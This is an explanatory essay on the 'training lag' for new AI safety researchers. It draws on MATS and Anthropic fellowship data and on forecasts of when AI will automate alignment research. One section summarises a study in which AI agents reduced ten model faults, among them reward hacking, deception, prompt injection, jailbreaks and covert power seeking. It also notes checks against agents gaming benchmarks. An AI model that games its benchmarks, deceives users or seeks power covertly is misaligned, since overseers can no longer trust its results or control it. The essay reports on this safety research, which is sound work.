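# Training new AI safety researchers before AI automates alignment research

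## What is the training lag, and why does AI progress set a deadline for it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. It is the largest part of technical AI safety research, and people do it at AI companies, universities, government institutes and small nonprofits. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, alignment researchers build the methods and datasets that train Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. They also test whether the models stay honest and harmless across a broad range of circumstances.

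The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *AI safety technical research*, places most technical safety work on a spectrum from empirical to theoretical. At the empirical end, researchers write code and run experiments on existing models. For example, they might test whether a model lies under pressure, then try to train it not to. At the theoretical end, researchers reason about systems that do not exist yet, prove theorems, and look for properties that a safe learning algorithm would have. Research leads propose projects and contributors carry them out. Contributors need to be very good programmers, while leads rely more on research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

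Field-building means recruiting, training and supporting people to work on AI safety. Field-builders run introductory courses, student groups and fellowships. A fellowship is a funded programme, lasting some months, in which a newcomer does research supervised by a mentor, who is an experienced researcher. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, 80,000 Hours reports that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, and gives field-builders much of the credit.

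The usual case for field-building is that it multiplies a person's impact. Bergal (2026), who funds such programmes at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that a person who spends a little time bringing one equally talented friend into the field almost doubles their own lifetime impact, because the friend goes on to contribute a whole career. 80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact, a seven-person organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of the 7,000 people it has reached now hold full-time AI safety roles, and if the courses made each of them only 10% more likely to join, BlueDot can claim the equivalent of almost 100 careers. Both calculations count whole careers, but a career in alignment research is worth much less if it has two productive years instead of thirty.

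### What it means for AI to automate the research

Automation of alignment research means AI systems doing research tasks that alignment researchers do now. To fix a fault in a model, for example, a researcher proposes a training method, runs the experiment, and checks that the fix holds in new situations without making the model worse at other things. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent searched the literature, wrote a proposal, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents reduced all ten faults they worked on, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and revealing private information.

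An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human help. These agents still work better on some problems than others. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks already measure, so they could use a score to check whether a fix worked. They contrast these faults with problems that can be assessed only by fallible human judgment, where an agent's errors could go undetected.

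AI automates research task by task, so a claim that "AI does alignment research" means little unless it names the tasks. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) orders the tasks by how soon AI can take them over. The first is carrying out fully specified experiments, and AI was already doing much of this in March 2026. The second is open-ended work within one technical area, such as designing a new test for a known fault. The third is turning a vague worry into a question precise enough to study, and the last is deciding which research directions deserve effort. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI stated its aim of safely building an automated AI researcher.

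### The training lag and the argument from it

The training lag is the time from a person's recruitment to the point where their research adds more to the field than supervising them takes away. Supervision counts because mentors are researchers too. A fellow who has published a paper is still in the training lag if the paper contributed less than the mentor could have in the time spent supervising it.

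It is less clear when the training lag begins. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Bergal that someone handed him a book on superintelligence in his first week of university, in 2015. He took degrees in preparation for safety work, began doing safety research on the side in 2022, went through the MATS fellowship in early 2023 and then started Apollo. His lag was about a year if counted from 2022 and about eight years if counted from 2015. Quoted training times often differ for this reason alone. 80,000 Hours says that exceptionally talented people from other quantitative fields have moved into safety research in less than a year, while others may need several years to build the skills.

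The worry about training people now runs as follows.

1. A new recruit takes L years to become productive. The test of this premise is how long it takes to become a productive AI safety researcher, and whether AI assistants and tutors are changing the answer.
2. AI systems will do much of alignment research T years from now. The test is how soon that will happen, and for which tasks.
3. After that date, human alignment research counts for much less. The test is which alignment work will still need people, and whether newcomers can learn it in time.
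4. A recruit therefore has roughly T − L years of full-value work, and where L is close to T or above it, recruiting yields little. Since nobody knows T, the test here is whether training is worth its cost when the date is uncertain.

The subtraction shows why the lag attracted little attention while people expected advanced AI to be far off. If T is fifteen years, a recruit who needs one year to train has fourteen years left and a recruit who needs four has eleven, which is a modest difference. If T is five years, the first recruit has four years left and the second has one.

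Premise 3 is the one people most often overlook, and it has stronger and weaker forms. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025), which advises student organisers, takes a strong form. It predicts that human safety researchers will be "largely obsolete" once AI can do 99% of the jobs that people now do entirely remotely, and concludes that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". That is plausible for an AI that capable, but such a system is far beyond an agent that tunes small models against benchmarks. Anyone who uses the date of the tuning agent for premise 2 and the obsolescence caused by the more capable system for premise 3 makes the deadline look closer than either milestone would justify.

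Between the two, some human work may become more valuable. Africa argues that the returns to senior researchers with good judgment rise sharply as experiments get cheap to run. This does little for newcomers, who are not yet senior, and Africa advises that people should no longer be funded mainly for their ability to implement.

A commenter on Bergal's post raised the worry without setting a fixed date, guessing that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will "forever lag behind frontier AI systems in AI research ability". In this scenario, recruits keep improving, but AI improves faster. Training also takes longer, because a mentor who can give an experiment to an agent gains less from giving it to a student. The commenter added that these newcomers would struggle to find mentors and collaborators. Others in the thread objected that most of the field's impact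 does not come through research, and one participant granted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications work. The argument is about training researchers, so it is not a case against field-building in general.

### Leong's nineteen years

In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, considered when different kinds of work on existential risk are worth most, and his reasoning strongly favoured early recruitment. Research on a specific danger is worth more later, when people can see the danger more clearly, while training and movement-building are worth more early because their results accumulate. Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later labour. He had in mind an expert survey whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most eminent researchers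 surveyed. With 25 to 35 years available, a few years of training was a minor delay. The case for training is weaker when less time remains for its results to accumulate.

In *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, Leong (2022) uses hypothetical figures to describe the problem from the point of view of someone starting a local AI safety group.

| Stage | Years | Running total | Does someone joining an established group wait for it? |
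|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a solid set of programmes | 2 | 2 | No |
| Scale the group up | 2 | 4 | No |
| Run it for successive cohorts | 5 | 9 | No |
| Members become capable researchers | 5 | 14 | Yes |
| Members do effective research | 5 | 19 | No, this is the return on the training |

Leong concluded that the critical period for technical research might be coming soon and that the one for movement-building might already have arrived, and urged would-be organisers to start soon. Leong also noted that the total could be even longer if people tend not to be effective until ten years in.

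The whole effort would take nineteen years to reach its full potential, including the time to train the last cohort and five years of that cohort's research. The first useful work would come much sooner, since a member who joined in the third year, once the programmes were solid, would be a capable researcher by the end of the seventh.

The example also adds together two delays. Programme lag is the time a new course, group or fellowship needs before it can train people well and in numbers, which is four years in Leong's example. Personal lag is the time one person needs after entering a programme that already runs, which is five years in the example. The L in the argument above is the personal lag. Someone deciding whether to found a new fellowship, rather than apply to an existing one, has to add the programme lag to L.

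Most recruits today are in the applicant's position. According to 80,000 Hours, the field-building organisations Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. Programme lag also looks shorter than Leong supposed, since 80,000 Hours has seen several organisations go from a pilot to reaching hundreds of people within a year or two. Some lag remains, because where existing programmes are full, someone has to create a place for each additional recruit.

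### The replies in 2022

Some of the readers who replied to Leong on the day the post appeared thought it too optimistic. Thomas Woodside argued that if timelines were short, the critical period for movement-building had already passed. If artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) was five years away, Woodside expected recruitment among undergraduates to "not matter at all", and even at ten years its usefulness might be nearly over. Woodside then limited the claim to undergraduates, since executives, policymakers and working machine-learning researchers need far less preparation. Aaron Scher agreed that outreach to people at graduate level and above could still help in the last five years before AGI.

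Woodside's conclusion depends on undergraduates needing most of those five years. Another commenter, Justis, had the impression that many of the top safety researchers did strong work almost at once, or after "just a year or so of spinning up", and guessed, possibly wrongly, that many sufficiently smart people do not need long. This is weak evidence about the average member of a student group, because people who became top researchers are likely to be the ones who learned fastest. It is still a reason to doubt "not matter at all", since a few fast learners may account for much of what a group achieves. Bergal gives examples, acknowledged to be partly cherry-picked, of people who came in through a Harvard student group as undergraduates and now work at OpenAI and at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advised organisers to favour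 graduate students, but one reader thought that undergraduates often look like the better choice when the window is only two years.

Abby Hoskin concluded from Leong's premises that people worried about short timelines should move from community-building to direct work on alignment. Leong replied that this would be right for someone confident of short timelines, but put the probability of short timelines at only 25–70% and suspected that humanity's best chances of survival lay in worlds where AI takes longer. Leong later added a note at the top of the post saying that the critical period had plausibly already passed and that the post was mainly for readers who expected more time.

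No one in these 2022 exchanges considered that the AI progress that sets the deadline may also speed up training, by giving each newcomer a tutor and a coding assistant. By 2026, a commenter on Bergal's post was counting on models to provide "uplift to fill in the gaps" in a recruit's experience. If L shrinks by as many years as T does, the recruit loses no productive time.

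## How long does it take to become a productive AI safety researcher?

Estimates of how long it takes to become a productive AI safety researcher range from three months to more than eight years, largely because they use different end points. A newcomer typically runs a useful experiment under supervision, then publishes a paper, then gets a full-time research post, and sometimes goes on to lead their own research agenda. They become productive somewhere along this path, but nobody has measured where. The closest thing to evidence that someone has reached that point is a job offer from an organisation that has already supervised them, because it has seen both their work and how much of a mentor's time it took.

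Most of the figures come from two fellowships. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) runs for 12 weeks in Berkeley, London or remotely, and MATS says about 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. In summer 2026 it had about 100 mentors and, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, offered places to 126 of 2,203 applicants. The Anthropic Fellows Program began in 2025 as a six-month pilot planned for 10 to 15 people. Anthropic wanted each fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. The program now lasts four months and takes several cohorts a year. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship that runs from September 2026 to February 2027, so it has no results yet.

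| Group | People | Published something | Went on to safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programmes | 72 survey respondents | 68% | 49% working or interning, 29% researching independently |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 (four months, after a ten-week programme) | 36, of whom 18 answered a follow-up | about 75% | 61% full time within five months |
| Anthropic, earliest figures (six months) | 10–15 places in the first cohort | over 80% | over 40% received a full-time offer from Anthropic |
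| Anthropic, all cohorts to autumn 2026 (now four months) | over 200 | over 65% | over 35% joined Anthropic |

The first row is from a 2024 survey completed by 46% of the alumni MATS contacted. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* reports the 80% figure for Anthropic's first cohort. The 40% figure is for what Anthropic called "previous cohorts" in an early-2026 call for applicants. It counts offers, so fewer people may have joined. The last row is the most recent and covers the most people.

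### A first useful experiment

Newcomers usually get their research question from the mentor who supervises their experiment. In Anthropic's programme, mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them. Newcomers can therefore start before they have developed research taste, which takes longest to learn. They only need to write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result.

Someone who can already program may learn this much in a few months. One training plan for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour, is meant for newcomers who know basic Python and machine learning. They spend at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, they take on more ambitious questions in sprints of a week or two. On that schedule, they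 run their first experiment that might interest anyone else in about the third month. Few areas of safety research are this quick to enter. Interpretability has plenty of tutorials, and newcomers can run experiments on small models cheaply and see results within minutes.

Learning research engineering from scratch takes longer. A self-study curriculum from 2022 divides it into seven levels: the arguments about AI risk, programming, machine learning, deep learning, transformers (the architecture behind modern language models), reimplementing published papers, and original experiments. Each level takes an estimated 100 to 200 hours, or 700 to 1,400 hours in total. That is 16 to 32 months at ten hours a week, or about four to eight months at forty.

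The student who wrote the curriculum had not yet worked as a research engineer and called the hours a very rough estimate. They may be too low, since the sixth level requires reproducing the main results of at least five papers in 100 to 200 hours. Google DeepMind's safety team described an easier test in a quote published by 80,000 Hours, saying it would probably interview an engineer who could reproduce one typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. On the other hand, the curriculum dates from before AI systems could write most of the code, so the work may now take less time.

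The two plans differ less than they appear to from their totals, because someone starting the interpretability plan has already done most of the second and third levels of the engineering curriculum.

### A first paper

The best evidence on papers is a tracker of alumni publications, which MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* breaks down by programme. The tracker lists extension fellows separately from those who did only the main programme. The table below combines the two groups and shows the figures as of May 2026.

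| MATS programme | Fellows | With at least one publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth, winter 2023–24 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| Sixth, summer 2024 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| Seventh, winter 2024–25 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| Eighth, summer 2025 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| Ninth, winter 2025–26 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

MATS warns that the ninth group had only had about six months to publish, while the sixth had had about two years. If the groups were otherwise alike, the typical fellow would publish a first paper between six months and a year after starting, and about a quarter would still have none after well over a year. But the groups differ somewhat, since the fifth has had the most time and has published less than the sixth or seventh. Fellows also spend some of the time before publication writing up their work and waiting for conference deadlines, so they get their first useful result before their first paper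 comes out.

Fellows' accounts fit this timing. Those in the spring 2024 extension generally felt they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main programme and were far from publishable results. The extension gave them another four months, and about three-quarters released a paper, blog post or codebase. In the tracker, 75% of extension fellows from the fifth to eighth programmes have a publication, compared with 59% of those who did only the main programme. The extra months probably help, but extension applicants in 2024 needed their mentor's endorsement, so stronger fellows were more likely to stay on.

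A survey of alumni in the third quarter of 2025 shows a similar pattern. In the responses MATS tabulates, 34 of 43 people from the fourth to sixth programmes reported a publication since the fellowship, compared with 22 of 30 from the seventh and 12 of 33 from the eighth, which had barely ended. A training lag would produce this pattern, but the survey is weak evidence on its own because some groups have as few as four people and respondents chose whether to answer. MATS (2026), an overview of the fellowship's selection data, treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

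The survey is less reliable on careers. In the table, 83% to 100% of each group work at an AI safety organisation, but the commentary gives 50% to 80% or more. The table also places 50% to 100% of each group at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models). If both columns were right, nearly everyone would work at a safety organisation and most would also work at a frontier lab. That is hard to believe, so the frontier-lab column is best ignored. The publication trend is more believable because the tracker shows the same trend for many more people.

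Anthropic's fellows appear to publish much faster, partly because Anthropic counts any work from the fellowship, however long it took to publish. Its fellows also have about $15,000 a month for computing, while a MATS fellow has $12,000 for the whole 12 weeks. The share of Anthropic fellows who published fell from over 80% to over 65% as the programme grew and became two months shorter. The newest fellows have also had the least time to publish, and the available figures do not show how much each of these factors mattered.

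A first publication is a loose measure of productivity. Among alumni of the first four MATS programmes, the most common kind was a post on the online forum LessWrong. Fellows need something to show employers, which favours projects they can finish in three months over deeper questions that take longer. A fellow could spend the programme on a deeper question and become a better researcher with nothing to publish. Mentors' opinions might be more informative. MATS reports average ratings of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 for fellows in the sixth to ninth programmes, with about 25% to 35% counted as high quality. But the ratings do not compare a fellow's work with what the mentor could have done in the same hours, so they cannot show when the training lag ended.

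### A full-time post

MATS reports that about four in five of its alumni do some kind of safety work. The earlier survey of its first four programmes found nearly the same share, 78%, between about six months and two years after the fellowship. Fewer have jobs at an organisation; in that survey, 29% were doing independent research, often on short-term grants and without a manager.

The extension follow-up shows how much this distinction matters. The 61% who were working full time on safety were 11 of the 18 respondents. A third of respondents were independent researchers, 22% were pursuing PhDs, and three people were unemployed. Only a few had joined established safety organisations, and MATS gives their share as 6% in one place and about 17% in another. No one who had planned to join a frontier lab's safety work was known to have succeeded, and fellows worried about job advertisements that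 asked for three to five years of software or machine-learning engineering.

These results are from 2024, and some fellows have since fared much better in hiring. More than a third of Anthropic's fellows joined the company. Anthropic had supervised them for four to six months before paying them a salary, so it presumably expected their work to be worth the money. These fellows had probably become productive, or were about to, within half a year of starting. They are an unusual group, however, and the outcomes of the rest are harder to interpret, because some went to other safety organisations and hiring depends on vacancies as well as skill.

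Some people need more than one fellowship, but most do not seem to move from one to the next. In a dataset of 647 participants and alumni of nine fellowships that can lead straight into a job, 12% had done another fellowship beforehand and 11% did another afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, which seems to take people at an earlier stage. The 11% probably underestimates how many will eventually do another, because the dataset includes people still in their first fellowship. The dataset also covers policy and journalism programmes, so it is weak evidence about researchers in particular.

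The shortest estimate comes from an adviser at 80,000 Hours who has spoken with hundreds of people hoping to work on AI risk. The adviser thinks that efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can "pivot within three months". That estimate is for finding a place in the field, and the accompanying advice covers policy, operations and communications jobs as well as research. The adviser says that for most of these jobs it is often enough to know what a transformer is and why it matters, without being able to build one. Research-heavy roles need more specialised expertise. People without relevant experience may first need an intermediate job for a year, perhaps in software engineering outside AI safety.

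With those qualifications, the claim is plausible. An experienced operations manager might change fields in three months, and so might a machine-learning engineer who already does similar work elsewhere. Three months is a poor estimate for anyone who still has to learn how to do research. A new employee may also need months of supervision before their work is worth more than the time spent supervising them, so even someone hired quickly may take months more to become productive.

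### Leading an agenda

MATS distinguishes iterators, who run experiments within an existing research agenda, from connectors, who create new agendas. Becoming a connector takes longer because it depends on research taste, which is slower to learn than programming because researchers may wait months to find out whether a question was worth asking.

The usual preparation is a PhD. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have one, and it takes four to six years. In the US, people who received doctorates in computer and information science in 2024 took a median of 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 7.0 years from the start of graduate school and 8.3 years from the bachelor's degree (*Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, from NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science and engineering).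 The last figure includes any time spent in a job before graduate school. The median age at completion was 30.8. These figures exclude people who didn't finish.

Only part of a PhD is training lag, because students publish throughout their degrees. 80,000 Hours points out that people spend the first couple of years of any research career learning the basics. Many PhD students have published before they start, since admission to a top-20 machine-learning programme takes something like one first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. The length of a PhD is a reasonable estimate of the time needed to lead research, but people can contribute sooner.

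Some people lead much sooner. At large AI companies the line between contributors and leads has blurred, and contributors can become leads without a doctorate. MATS reports that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, including Hobbhahn's Apollo Research. When 80,000 Hours asked the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda how he had accomplished so much within four years, he attributed it mostly to luck. He had entered interpretability when it was exciting but tiny, and someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can quickly become one of its most experienced people. This is harder in interpretability now, but a newcomer might still manage it in a newer area.

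### The years before a fellowship

Fellowships choose people who can already do much of the work, so their short training times do not apply to beginners. MATS tells applicants that about 4% to 7% get in and that the strongest have a record of research or of skill in their chosen area. It suggests preparing through research programmes such as SPAR, technical boot camps such as ARENA, self-directed projects, or a master's degree or PhD with a strong supervisor. Any of these can take months, and a PhD takes years, but the length of the fellowship does not include that time.

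Fellowships favour experienced applicants at each stage of selection. For summer 2026, MATS based half of each empirical applicant's score on research skills and most of the rest on technical ability. It scaled the research score by relevance, counting experience directly related to the applicant's chosen projects in full and experience in a distant field at 60%. For the eighth and ninth programmes, an applicant's existing publication record was the strongest predictor of whether they would publish afterwards. A good part of the fellowships' results therefore reflects skills that fellows already had when they arrived.

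The applicant pool is also highly educated. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 28% of applicants to the winter 2025–26 programme were at doctoral level, up from 20% for summer 2024, and another 36% were at master's level. Undergraduates do get in, but they compete with these applicants. Anthropic aimed its first cohort of fellows at mid-career technical professionals. It now tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and mentions successful fellows from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. These fellows didn't need to train in AI safety first, but most had presumably spent years on another quantitative subject.

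About 26% of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 programme had applied before. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 15.2% of these returning applicants made at least one mentor's shortlist, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. They may have improved in the meantime, or people who had come close may have been more likely to reapply. MATS cannot yet separate the two explanations. MATS runs two programmes a year, so a rejected applicant waits about six months for another chance. Successful applicants also wait several months to start, since applications for the June 2026 programme closed on January 18.

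MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025, which complicates any comparison between years. If recent fellows do good work sooner than earlier ones did, tighter selection could account for some or all of the improvement. None of these figures come from comparing fellows with similar people who just missed a place, so they cannot show how much time a fellowship saves. When alumni of the first four programmes gave their own estimates, 10% said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

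A beginner goes through three stages before becoming productive: learning the prerequisites, waiting for a place, and doing research until it is worth more than the supervision it requires. Fellowship figures measure only the last stage, but they are still the right figures for some recruitment decisions. When a programme recruits an engineer with eight years of experience, only the remaining training uses up time before AI automates alignment research. A first-year student still has to go through all three stages.

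### Two timelines

A software engineer who programs well but knows no machine learning could start a fellowship six to eleven months after beginning full-time study. The engineer can skip the programming level of the 2022 curriculum. The other five levels, up to reimplementing papers, take 500 to 1,000 hours, or three to six months. If the engineer applies on finishing them, the wait from application deadline to the start of the programme is about three months at Anthropic and four to five at MATS. The engineer might run a useful experiment within the first month or so of the fellowship.

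If the engineer publishes at the pace of MATS fellows, they will finish their first paper six to twelve months after the fellowship starts. They could get a job before then, since some Anthropic fellows join the company after four months. A MATS fellow who takes the extension finishes nine to fifteen months after starting. Preparation alone takes one to two years for someone studying ten hours a week in the evenings.

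For a first-year university student who has never programmed and studies ten hours a week alongside a four-year degree, the first six levels take 600 to 1,200 hours, or 14 to 28 months. The student could then work with a mentor part time, publish before graduating, and enter a fellowship afterward.

| Threshold | Software engineer, full-time study | First-year student, ten hours a week |
|---|---|---|
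| First useful experiment | 7–12 months | 1½–2½ years |
| First paper | 1–2 years | 2–3½ years |
| Full-time research post | 10 months to 2 years | 4½–5½ years |
| Leading an agenda | Several more years, with little data | 10–12 years, if through a PhD |

The last figure for the student adds four years of undergraduate study to the official median time to a PhD, which is 5.7 years from the start of the programme or 8.3 years from the bachelor's degree. Every figure in the table assumes that the person finds a mentor and gets into a fellowship on the first attempt. Most applicants do not, and a rejection typically adds about half a year.

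A determined student can go much faster. Studying full time through a 12-week summer and ten hours a week during 30 weeks of term adds up to nearly 800 hours in the first year. That could be enough to start reimplementing papers by the end of that year and to work with a mentor in the second.

If AI takes over most of the work in five years, the engineer has three or four years of productive research after training. The student who waits until after graduation for a post has almost none. The student who finds a mentor in the second year might have two or three, though much of that would be part-time alongside a degree.

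## How soon will AI systems do much of alignment research?

The five years in that example were only an assumption. Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research range from 2027 to 2040, but they refer to different events, and none is specifically about alignment research.

### Ten faults and a score for each

Chen and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence of what agents can do now. Their agents reduced ten known faults in small models that had plenty of room to improve. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel, using a literature survey that four other agents had prepared. In each round, an agent read the others' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. Another AI system read the code and rejected any method that trained on benchmark questions or copied a stronger model's answers. If the method passed, the agent trained the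 model, and a separate program posted the score for all five agents to see.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 50% to 80% on a benchmark has closed 60% of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the shares closed, so a method that left one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault. The table shows the best result Chen and colleagues reported for each fault.

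| Fault | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has privately judged false, when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
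| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
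| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

An agent that tries 200 methods against the same benchmarks may find one that scores well without changing the model's behaviour more generally. Chen and colleagues therefore tested each fix on a further benchmark that the agents had never seen. For power seeking this was a new set of text-based games, and for prompt injection it was a setting where the model used software tools. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten faults. The fixes also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all of them held up in Petri, an automated audit in which one AI talks to another and tries to provoke the fault. However, when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the fix did not generalise. The agents' success depended on a varied set of benchmarks that people had chosen and checked by hand.

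The check for side effects was weaker. The fixed models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because, with only 200 test questions, their check could not reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A company would have to consider a loss of that size before using such a fix in a product.

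### How the agents compared with researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for methods. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

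The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not run their ideas, see the scores and revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, probably as much because these were untested first ideas as because of the researchers' ability. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the comparison. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the researchers 20%, but Anthropic says that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

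In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and 30 without them, and the two groups did about equally well. The agents apparently did not need an experienced person to suggest a direction, but they did rely on the literature. In a single run on sycophancy, removing the literature review cut the share of the gap closed from 29% to 21%. Of all the sycophancy methods, 98% used one published technique. The agents were mostly refining published methods, which MATS calls an iterator's work and which most fellows do first.

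It is less clear how well these results carry over to the models that companies release. In an earlier experiment from April 2026, Anthropic gave agents the problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers had recovered 23% of the strong model's potential in seven days. The agents reached 97% after five more days and 800 hours of combined work. But according to the technology news site The Decoder, the gains vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production.

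The newer study has a more encouraging result. Claude Sonnet 5, the weaker model, spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, which covered only the ten faults, so the two versions could still differ in ways nobody measured.

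Every task in the study had a benchmark or an automated audit. The results therefore do not show whether agents can find a fault that nobody has noticed, or study one so rare that no benchmark exists. They also do not show whether the fixes still work after a company trains the model heavily on other tasks. Even if agents could do everything in the study, people would still have to decide what to measure.

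### What the companies' own figures measure

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

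The 46% success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If they handed over a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be doing about 15% of such tasks unaided. OpenAI's researchers have also been delegating harder work over time, so the rate may understate how fast the agents are improving. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks with a clear outcome. Over the preceding six months, researchers had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

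Anthropic has estimated the share of its research and development work that AI leads, which is closer to what a recruit needs to know. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The figure is one of three measures of the pace of AI development that the company published (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

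Both companies' figures cover AI research in general, much of which goes into making models more capable. The share for alignment research alone could be higher, since the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did so well on measurable faults, or lower, since much alignment work has no score to optimise.

Two other tests cover parts of research that are harder to score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This test comes closer to measuring research taste, although the researcher's choice isn't always right. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which Epoch, a research institute that studies AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its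 own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest public models.

The pace of improvement is increasing. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found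 most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

### Forecasts and the events they forecast

OpenAI's date is the one most directly about research. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that works on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI gives no probability of reaching this goal. It says it met its previous goal on time, in September 2026. That goal was an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

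Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A linear extrapolation gives a similar answer. Claude's share rose by about 25 percentage points in the six months to August 2026, and at that rate it would reach 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December. But this projection uses just two estimates, six months apart, and agents presumably took over the easiest work first. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

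Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, a leading company has an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers by September 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors presented this as one plausible path, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. Mowshowitz now thinks progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

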